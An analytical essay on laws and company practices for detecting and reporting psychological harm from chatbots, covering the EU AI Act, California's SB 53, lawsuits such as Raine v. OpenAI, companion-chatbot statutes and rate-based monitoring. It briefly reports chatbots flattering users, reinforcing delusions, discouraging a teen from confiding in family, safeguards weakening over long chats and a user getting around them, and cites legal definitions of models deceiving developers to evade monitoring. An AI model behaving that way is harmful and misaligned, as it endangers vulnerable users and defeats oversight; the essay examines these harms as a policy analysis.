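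The definition does not specify whether "health" includes mental health. It probably does, since the Commission counts psychological harm under Article 5 of the same Act. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI removes most of the doubt for companies that sign it, because its reporting rules refer to both mental and physical health.

Two duties use this definition, but only one currently matters for chatbots. The other, in Article 73, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems are mainly those that companies and public bodies use in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment or law enforcement, and those that perform safety functions in regulated products. A chatbot for general conversation is normally neither. The July 2026 amendments also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for products.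 They did not postpone Article 73 itself, but it applies to practically nobody until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk take effect.

The duty that matters in December 2026 is Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The obligation began in August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing it. The European Commission considers a serious incident here to be any of the four outcomes in Article 3(49) or a serious cybersecurity breach. Official help with this duty is limited because, as the law firm Freshfields points out, the Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting covers only Article 73.

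The law also has a transition period, so models on the market before August 2025 need not comply until August 2027. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, so a chatbot with a new name may still benefit from the delay.

The Code sets deadlines for the first report, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

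| Outcome | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

A company needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that its model was responsible. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and let users and third parties report incidents to them. Such reports are valuable for psychological harm because a user's family may know about a hospital admission that the company could not infer from the conversation.

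### California's higher threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a far higher threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The list does not include encouraging suicide, which is a separate crime in California.

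The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, but only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

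The numbers in these definitions are clear, but the definitions exclude almost all the harms considered here. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both figures. The single-incident requirement would probably also exclude a series of suicides, as OpenAI's similar figures would. California regulates companion chatbots under a different law, which relies on warning signs in conversations.

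### How courts draw the line afterwards

In the United States, much of the law on psychological harm from chatbots is coming from lawsuits. After someone is injured, judges and juries decide whether the company behaved reasonably or sold a defective product. Other companies can infer from those decisions what they should have done.

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case Megan Garcia brought over the death of her son. She sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The defendants argued in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was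 speech.

Conway also treated the app as a product under product liability law, but only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. That distinction works well for features that keep users online, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that reinforces a delusion, because the alleged defect is largely in what the chatbot says. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

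*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar issues about a general-purpose chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claimed defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. According to their complaint, ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The case had not reached trial by early 2026.

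If the Raines' figure is right, the company had data that could have triggered a response, and the dispute is about whether the law required it to act. A ruling on that point would matter more to other developers than the size of any damages.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act without waiting for a bereaved family to sue. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from user engagement. The FTC can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

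To find a practice unfair, however, the agency must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says emotional harm will not ordinarily be enough. A user's lost savings would meet the test more easily than the delusion that led to the loss.

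### Waiting for harm that nobody can measure

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73. But an event generally counts as a serious incident only if harm has already happened. Gomez and colleagues find only partial exceptions, for infringements of fundamental rights in the EU and for deceptive models in California. A company may therefore have no duty to report a near miss, even if its chatbot could fail in the same way with the next user. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance, lists the choice between precautionary and purely reactive incident management among the contested issues.

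Article 5 is less open to this objection because it covers harm that is reasonably likely. A company could therefore break the ban on manipulation for months, with serious harm likely but not yet visible, and still have no incident to report.

The word "serious" is harder to apply. An employee assessing a physical injury could look for a hospital admission or a permanent impairment, but mental injury has few such markers, and most of them never appear in a chat log. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers have no measurable threshold for when harm to health becomes serious. One company might report every user who seems to have lost touch with reality, while another reports only deaths, and both could say they had read the law in good faith.

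Legislators can set more precise thresholds. EU rules on computer failures at financial firms use figures such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. But psychological harm is much harder to count than the effects of an outage.

Defenders of legal standards reply that vagueness is useful. A fixed number encourages companies to stay just below it and may miss harms that nobody foresaw. Courts have applied the duty to take reasonable care to successive new technologies without needing a new statute each time. They also clarify what general terms mean. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices relies on an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed and observant. In 2024 the Court of Justice clarified that such a consumer may still have cognitive biases that impair their decisions. The ruling helps anyone bringing a manipulation case,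 and the AI Act's guidelines cite it.

It also took 19 years. Courts can clarify the law only in cases that reach them, and settlements like the one in *Garcia* prevent a final ruling. Regulators can be quicker. The Commission published its guidelines two days after Article 5 took effect. The reply is fairly convincing for the bans, where officials can spend months examining a product with expert help, but much less convincing for reporting, where an employee has a few days to decide whether one user's suffering is serious.

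### The invented case under the second view

If the user with the secret mission lives in the EU, Article 5(1)(a) is the most promising rule. The chatbot presented a false belief as true, the user spent their savings because of it, and the financial and psychological harm looks significant. The company would probably answer that the behaviour was incidental, that its safeguards were reasonable, and that the delusion came from an illness it didn't know about. If the user has a long-term mental illness, a regulator might also consider Article 5(1)(b), but would have to show that the system exploited the illness. Either investigation would examine the product as a whole and probably begin long after the sixth week.

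The reporting duty could apply sooner, perhaps by the fourth or fifth week. A delusion that has led someone to lose their friends and savings is arguably already serious harm to mental health, but the duty would apply only if the company noticed the harm and accepted that description. The first mention of not wanting to live, in the sixth week, is a sign of danger, not a new harm. If the company decided that night that the case was reportable, it would still have 15 days to send its first report to the AI Office, which has no means of reaching the user. If the user died, the deadline would be 10 days.

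SB 53 would not apply in any week. An American user, or their family, could sue after the harm had occurred. They would have a clearer claim for the money than for the distress, since American courts have traditionally been wary of claims for purely emotional injury.

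## Third view: act on warning signs in a conversation

On the third view, companies should respond whenever a conversation suggests that someone is at risk or may endanger others, regardless of how the model scored before release and even if no statute would yet recognise a harm. In the case of the user with the secret mission, a supporter of this view would start with what the user typed. Neither of the first two views would have required anyone to reach that user in time to help. Legislators and regulators in the United States, China and Australia have adopted versions of this idea, though most of their rules focus on suicide and self-harm.

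### Acting before anyone is hurt

A doctor whose patient describes a plan to end their life acts without waiting for an attempt or needing to know what caused the despair. A chatbot company can likewise act on warning signs in a conversation, whether the user's trouble began with the chatbot, a divorce or a long illness.

The company may also see the signs before anyone else, partly because people sometimes tell a machine things they would hide from a person. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), an experiment with an on-screen virtual interviewer. They told some participants that the interviewer was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing personal information and showed sadness more intensely. A single laboratory interview is very different from months with a companion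 app, but the result makes it plausible that people tell a chatbot about some crises before they tell anyone else.

A response inside the conversation can also arrive within seconds, long before any report reaches a regulator. The mildest responses, such as a kind question or a phone number, do little harm if the user turns out not to need them, so a company can reasonably offer them on much weaker evidence than a regulator would need for a fine.

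### How clinicians grade suicidal thoughts

Clinicians already have tools for deciding how urgently to respond. One of the best known is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Posner, Brown, Stanley and colleagues evaluated in a 2011 paper of the same name. Its short version has six questions, and people without psychiatric training can ask them. Five concern thoughts of increasing severity:

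1. a wish to be dead or not to wake up;
2. thoughts of ending one's life, without any idea of how;
3. thoughts that include a possible method, but no intention of acting;
4. some intention of acting, without a worked-out plan;
5. a plan and the intention of carrying it out.

The sixth and last question is about behaviour, such as past attempts or preparations. The interviewer asks everyone questions one, two and six, but asks questions three to five only if the answer to question two is yes.

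Each organisation chooses its own responses. In a common hospital scheme, staff refer patients at level 1 or 2 to mental health care. At level 3, they get a specialist's opinion during the visit and consider safety precautions. At level 4 or 5, or after suicidal behaviour in the past three months, they take precautions immediately, which may mean someone stays with the patient until a specialist arrives.

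In one study reported by Posner and colleagues, the severity of adolescents' worst earlier suicidal thoughts, as rated on the scale, predicted further attempts among those who had already attempted suicide. Yet in its 2022 guideline on self-harm, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence told clinicians not to use such scales to predict suicide or decide who should receive treatment, and to focus on the person's needs instead. The scale is therefore easier to defend as a guide to what to ask next and how quickly to respond than as a way to predict suicide.

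Two of its features would suit a chatbot, though the new laws make little use of either. A more severe sign gets a stronger response, and an unclear answer leads to another question.

### What the new laws require

New York was the first state to act. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (State of New York, 2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) followed five months later with a similar duty and extra rules for minors. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) goes further on manipulation. Oregon passed its own law in the same month as Washington, and both laws take effect on the same day, according to *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (Mayer Brown,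 2026).

China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). In Australia, the technology industry drafted codes that the online safety regulator, eSafety, registered and now enforces. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) explains that the codes aim mainly to keep children away from pornography, violence and self-harm material.

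| Place | Trigger | Required response | Users covered | Reporting | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to crisis services | All users of AI companions | None | November 2025 |
| California | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to crisis services | All users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for known minors | Yearly report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
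| Australia | Risk that children will generate or see restricted material, including self-harm material | Prevent the material or check ages; provide crisis and mental health information | Mainly children | Compliance report when the regulator asks for one | 9 March 2026 |
| China | Extreme emotion; clear danger to life or health; major financial loss; signs of dependence | Calming content; practical help and a call to a guardian or emergency contact; reminders that the user is talking to AI | Users of services offering continuing emotional interaction, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | Safety assessments sent to provincial regulators | 15 July 2026 |
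| Washington | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Referral to crisis services | All users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for minors | Yearly publication of the number of crisis referrals | 1 January 2027 |

The three American laws in the table require the same minimum response, a referral, whether a user expresses a passing wish to be dead or describes a detailed suicide plan. California also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which could mean something like the Columbia scale, but the statute doesn't connect the result to any particular response.

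Reporting has a similar limitation. Operators in California and Washington must disclose how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. A low figure could mean that few users were in danger or that the company missed many who were. The disclosures would be more useful if companies also had to estimate how many at-risk users they missed.

It is also unclear how far these laws apply to general-purpose chatbots. California's law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It probably covers a general assistant that remembers its users. New York's law is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotions, and exempts products designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research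 or technical help. The maker of a general assistant could plausibly argue that this exemption applies.

### China's broader triggers

The Chinese measures come closest to a graded response. When a provider finds that a user is in extreme emotional distress, it must promptly generate content that calms them and encourages them to seek help. When there are clear signs of danger to life or health, or the user faces or has already suffered a major financial loss, the provider must intervene with practical help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. No American law in the table treats the loss of a user's savings as a warning sign.

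Under the measures' rules on dependence, providers may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence and damage real relationships, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI. The measures also require a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, whether or not the user seems dependent, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所.

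An earlier draft was stricter. In December 2025 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), China's internet regulator, proposed that a human take over the conversation when a user explicitly said they would attempt suicide or self-harm. The draft would also have made providers report to the authorities when they found a user at serious risk. The final text contains neither duty. Human takeover would have been expensive for a service with millions of users, and untrained staff might have done it badly. But without it, the measures leave the first response largely to the system the user has been talking to.

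Enforcement may also be weak. Fines under the measures themselves are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's life or health has been harmed. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service. New York can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

Chinese scholars disagree about how well the rules fit the problem. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws and finds that the American approach lets users decide what form artificial intimacy takes, with the law intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships too. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, are more critical of the final measures, objecting that the criteria for vulnerable groups are too simple and proposing to add a person's mental condition. That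 change would matter for delusions, since a 35-year-old with a history of psychosis currently gets no more special protection than any other 35-year-old.

### Australia's concern with material

The duties in the Australian codes depend more on what a service could show a child than on what a user reveals. eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) requires providers of chatbots that can generate restricted material to rate the risk that Australian children will use them to generate it. Providers of services rated high-risk have the most duties, including setting aside a dedicated place on the service for details of outside counselling and support. The regulator can demand a compliance report at most once in any 12 months. The code took effect on 9 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety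 Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)*.

This approach would catch a chatbot that describes self-harm to a 14-year-old, but it would do little for an adult whose chatbot warmly agrees that strangers are sending them signals. The codes carry fines of up to A$49.5 million for ignoring a direction to comply.

In October 2025, the regulator eSafety questioned four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Nomi, Chai and Chub AI did not direct users to crisis or mental health support when they detected self-harm in a user's messages. Nomi and Chub AI also had no staff dedicated to trust and safety. A single-level rule requiring a referral is crude, but it would have been an improvement for users of all three services.

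### Responses inside the conversation

Larger developers have set up more escalation steps than the law requires, and the first is usually a change in how the model writes. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language. The next step is grounding, which means bringing the conversation back to ordinary facts without mocking the user or playing along. OpenAI gave the example of someone who feels invincible after two nights without sleep. A supportive reply might accidentally encourage that person, so OpenAI planned for ChatGPT to explain the danger of sleep deprivation and suggest rest.

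If a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT directs them to a crisis line. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes a small separate model that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk, including in fiction, and triggers a banner with contact details for human support. Character.AI announced a simpler version in 2024, a pop-up that appears when a user types certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. Checking for set phrases is easy, but it misses the many people in despair who never use them.

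Break reminders respond to time instead of content. OpenAI shows them during long sessions, and Character.AI announced one for sessions that reach an hour. In September 2025 OpenAI also said it would begin moving some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before answering, whichever model the user had chosen. A drawback is that the user might notice a change of personality halfway through a painful conversation, but OpenAI judged that the slower models followed its safety rules more consistently.

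Ending the chat is the last step and the hardest to justify when the user is in crisis. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, but told them not to use it if the user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. Character.AI's approach is blunter, since according to eSafety it has removed the chat function from its product for under-18s.

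None of these documents gives the exact trigger for each step. The company has a decent reason to keep some triggers private, because users who want to avoid a safeguard could learn to phrase things differently. But without the triggers, outsiders can't check whether the company followed its own steps.

OpenAI admitted a more serious weakness. Its safeguards work best in short exchanges, and the effect of safety training may fade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might offer a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. Long conversations are also where slow harms build up. A separate monitoring model may be less prone to this weakness because the user hasn't spent weeks persuading it. However, it can only detect problems it has been taught to recognise.

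### Signs without a protocol

Suicide risk is unusual in having short screening questions, recognised levels and an obvious place to send people. Clinicians have structured interviews for delusions, but these take training and time, and a good interviewer also wants to know the person's background. A user who writes that God has given them a mission may be losing touch with reality or may be describing a religious calling. Emotional dependence is just as hard to judge, since three hours a night talking to a chatbot could be a sign of trouble or a harmless hobby, depending on the person. The Chinese measures require action on "excessive" dependence but don't define the term.

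A successfully manipulated user may feel fine and show no warning signs, so the evidence of manipulation is in the chatbot's messages. Washington's law sensibly lists chatbot behaviors toward minors that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. These include excessive praise meant to foster attachment, encouraging secrecy from parents, and expressing loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave. A reviewer could check a transcript for all of these without diagnosing anyone. But the list protects only minors, and only when the product is directed at them or its operator knows their age.

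Supporters of the third view can answer that protocols take time to develop and work on new ones has begun. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on responses to psychosis, mania, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. This is encouraging, but a developer's test of its own model still falls short of a tool that independent clinicians have validated.

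A second objection is that slow harm may never produce a message worth flagging. Each night's conversation could be only slightly stranger than the last, so a system that examines them one at a time would find nothing remarkable. Time limits don't solve this either. A teenager in California who stops after two hours and fifty minutes every night would never receive the statutory break reminder, and California requires no such reminder for adults. Looking across weeks for longer hours of use, fewer mentions of friends and increasingly fixed beliefs would probably catch more cases, but the company would have to keep something close to a psychological profile of every user, including the great majority who are well. It might not do this accurately, and many users might reasonably refuse even if it did.

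The third objection is that the referral itself may do harm. Someone who finally describes how bad things are, and gets a paragraph of standard text and a phone number in reply, may conclude that even the AI wants to be rid of them. They may also learn not to mention it again, which removes the warning sign this approach depends on.

The laws don't require a company to behave this way. A chatbot can give the number and continue the conversation, and Washington's statute expressly allows people as well as software to make the referral. Companies also shouldn't avoid the subject of suicide for fear of planting the idea. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about them. Researchers or clinicians asked most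 of the questions, so the result may not fully apply to chatbots.

In California, however, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while none of the three American laws penalises a clumsy or needless referral. A cautious legal department will therefore prefer the standard referral paragraph to the Columbia scale's follow-up questions. The questions would be more helpful, but if a user disclosed a plan, the company would know about it with nobody in the room to stay with them.

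### Six weeks of warning signs

How soon the third view would help the user with the secret mission depends almost entirely on which signs count. A company that watched only for signs of suicide risk would do nothing for five weeks, even as it saw the user drop their friends and spend their savings. Neither is a trigger under the laws of New York, California or Washington.

In the sixth week the user says for the first time that they do not want to live. If the chatbot falls within the state's definition, it probably has to make a referral that night. The remark would be level 1 on the Columbia scale, the lowest, and many hospitals would respond with a routine referral. A clinician who knew the rest of the story would be far more worried and would want to ask whether the user thought the mission required their death. A chatbot that only gave a helpline number would not find out. The number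 also wouldn't help with the delusion, and the user might well see it as a test of loyalty to the mission.

China's rules would apply earlier if this chatbot offered continuing emotional interaction and was not just a general assistant. The user would see reminders about time from the first night they stayed for more than two hours. A reminder that AI was writing the replies might follow in the second or third week, once the dependence became visible, but it would do little for someone who already knew this and believed the AI had chosen them. Once the user lost the savings, perhaps in the fourth or fifth week, the provider would have to intervene and call the emergency contact, who could be one of the friends the user had dropped.

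The earliest and mildest useful response would have come in the first or second week, before the user had given up anything for the mission. The model could have declined to confirm the mission, asked how the user was sleeping and suggested talking it over with a friend. None of the American laws requires this response, and it would work only if the model recognised the belief as a warning sign while the belief still looked like an interesting idea.

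## Fourth view: act when rates of harm change across all users

A reviewer who reads one conversation at a time can miss a problem that is obvious in the totals. Supporters of the fourth view want companies and regulators to track how often each kind of harm, or sign of harm, occurs among all users, and to act when a rate rises abnormally or passes a preset limit, even if no single case is serious.

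### Small harms that add up

Suppose a developer's update makes a chatbot agree with users slightly more often. Most users notice nothing, but several thousand who were already inclined to believe something strange become a little surer of it, sleep less and see their friends less. None of their conversations contains an emergency, and no individual's condition would count as serious harm in law, so nobody intervenes. The combined harm could still exceed the harm in a single case that reaches the newspapers, and the developer could prevent much of it by withdrawing the update.

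Rates also help establish cause, which is difficult to do from one person's case. If signs of delusion become more common just after an update, but not among users who still have the old version, the update is the likely explanation. For this reason, Gomez and colleagues recommend comparing rates of harm with a baseline.

Imperfect measurements are more useful for tracking harm across all users than for judging individual cases. A classifier, a model that sorts conversations into categories, might wrongly flag so many healthy users that nobody should call a user's family because of a flag. But if its error rate stays the same from week to week, it can still reveal a trend.

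### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues came to this view by testing rules of a more familiar kind. They designed a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the system in scope, or does existing law exclude it, as the AI Act does for military systems?
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a model's weights, or has the developer lost control?
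4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached one of the top two levels of a five-level severity scale?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others?
8. Was this a near miss that revealed a weakness affecting other systems or countries?

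There are three possible outcomes. A "no" to either of the first two questions leads straight to "discard", which means that the incident needs no international response. In the framework's flowchart, a "yes" to question 3, 5, 6 or 7 leads to "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate. A "yes" to question 8 leads to "alert", which means sharing information or offering support. Question 4 doesn't determine the outcome by itself, but it lets the assessor treat several minor incidents as one larger one.

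The researchers then applied the framework to ten incidents. For each one, they asked which question would have triggered a response and what evidence would have been available at the time. They also varied the facts to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
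| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed AI role | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities before a school shooting | Discard |
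| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign using AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role, such as the espionage. Psychological harm was harder to qualify because individual conversations were too minor, so the researchers had to assess them as a cluster. The two versions of their paper give different reasons why the cluster qualified. The shorter version cites its combined severity, while the longer one cites its spread across borders and calls the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. The evidence of that spread was thin. OpenAI's count of affected users was a global total, and most reports of deaths and hospital admissions came from the United States, so the researchers inferred harm elsewhere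 from the models' worldwide use.

The school shooting shows a different limit. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations, but the researchers judged that AI had not caused the attack, so the case failed at question 1.

Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who designed the framework also scored it. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge the incidents differently. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how such rules can fail than of how often they do.

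### Four ways that rules miss harm

Gomez and colleagues trace the failures to four design patterns, which they also find in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

One problem with this approach is that it waits for confirmed harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model's weights but never learn what the thief does with them. Public health officials avoid this problem for a few diseases. Under World Health Organization rules, for example, countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would allow escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. They apply these conditions to weapons, stolen weights and loss of control, but a user's detailed suicide plan arguably meets them too.

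Another pattern is assessing every incident separately. At the peak of the Grok incident, users were generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Each image might count as moderate harm, but the total was plainly severe. The researchers propose grouping incidents that involve the same technical component, the same behaviour in different models, or the same kind of use. Excessive agreement with users, for example, is a behaviour that could link cases at several companies.

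Rules also fail when they rely on legal terms that staff cannot test. To report an infringement of fundamental rights obligations under the AI Act, a company would first have to list the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one and work out how an infringement would appear in its data. Few employees could do that in the days after an incident.

The fourth pattern matters most for psychological harm. Lawmakers have written their rules for distinct events, but much of this harm is ongoing. Question 6 of the researchers' own framework has the same defect. People use the largest chatbots in most countries, so any ongoing harm crosses borders every day and the answer is always "yes". Officials who accept that answer will learn to ignore the warnings, while those who decide that an ongoing harm isn't an incident will get no warning, even if the harm doubles.

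### Tolerances and their models in finance

The proposed remedy is tolerance-based monitoring, which calls for action when a harm's rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, not whenever the harm exists. Developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm. Companies would then measure these harms continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots as they do now. The last step would be to set limits. A reportable event could be a sudden spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed level.

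Agreeing on categories could take years. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest starting with working definitions, "even if imperfect", and refining them later. This seems right, provided companies keep enough underlying data to recalculate old figures when a definition changes.

Financial regulators already use some of these ideas. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major computer incidents, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". The incident must affect critical services. It must also either involve a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses or meet at least two other thresholds, which include:

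- more than 10% of the service's clients affected, or more than 100,000 clients;
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for critical functions;
- an impact in at least two member states;
- costs and losses above €100,000.

Most firms must also check every month for recurring incidents. Several minor incidents count as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major one.

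The use of both a percentage and a number is worth copying. The European Commission added the number mainly for large firms, where a great many clients could suffer without making up 10% of the total. For a chatbot with 800 million users, 10% would be 80 million people, and 100,000 people would be one user in 8,000. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is open to argument about whether to judge harm by the proportion of users or the total, and setting both limits would avoid this.

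The grouping rule is less helpful. On a very large chatbot, two similar cases would probably occur within minutes of each other, well inside the rule's six months. Grouping them would turn an ongoing condition into one permanent major incident, which is the problem tolerances are supposed to solve.

Gomez and colleagues also cite the Bank of England's impact tolerances. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/21 Operational resilience*, British banks and insurers must set the maximum tolerable disruption to each important service, including how long it may last. If a bank judges that losing a service for five days would threaten the country's financial stability, it must set its tolerance within five days.

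The comparison only partly fits, because these tolerances limit the impact of a single disruption, and the Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to ignore how often disruptions are likely to occur. A rate of psychological harm measures frequency. Fraud monitoring is a closer comparison, since financial firms compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a tolerance. But the Bank's approach has an advantage over a pure baseline, because firms set the limit at the point where further disruption becomes dangerous, whatever level of disruption they are used to.

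### When a rise means something

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, an estimate based on its own analysis of conversations. Among 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Gomez and colleagues also apply the 0.07% figure to suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI's estimate covers only psychosis and mania. A regulator who relied on the paper's description would set a limit for suicidal thoughts using a count of people with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

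With so many users, chance has little effect on the total. If each user independently had a 0.07% probability of being in the count, the standard deviation, a measure of typical random variation, would be:

√(800,000,000 × 0.0007 × 0.9993) ≈ 750 people

A 1% rise would add 5,600 people, more than seven times the typical random variation in one week's count and about five times the typical chance difference between two weeks. This assumes that the company checks every user. In a random sample of one million, it would expect to find about 700 people, with random variation of about 26, or nearly 4%, so it couldn't tell a 1% rise from chance.

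A large developer can therefore detect very small changes, but it can't decide from statistics alone which ones deserve a response. Examinations, holidays or a frightening news story might move the rate by 1%, so a 1% limit would trigger constantly. A 50% limit would allow another 280,000 people to show signs of psychosis or mania before anyone had to act. The choice of limit depends on how ill those people are, how much of the rise the chatbot caused and how much the response would burden everyone else.

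The company must also rule out a change in how it measures harm. Suppose a new version of the classifier wrongly flags one more person in every 10,000. The count would rise by about 80,000, or 14%, even if no one's health had changed. The company would find the error by running both versions on the same conversations for a few weeks.

Changes in the user base can be just as misleading. If 100 million new people joined and only 0.03% of them showed signs of psychosis or mania, the overall rate would fall from 0.07% to about 0.066%, even though 30,000 more people would be showing signs. Comparing users of similar age, country and length of use would help. Better still, the company could give an update to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves.

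### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

No AI framework that Gomez and colleagues examined includes tolerances of this kind. The closest legal duty in the EU comes from the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had disclosed about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot under the Act's strictest rules.

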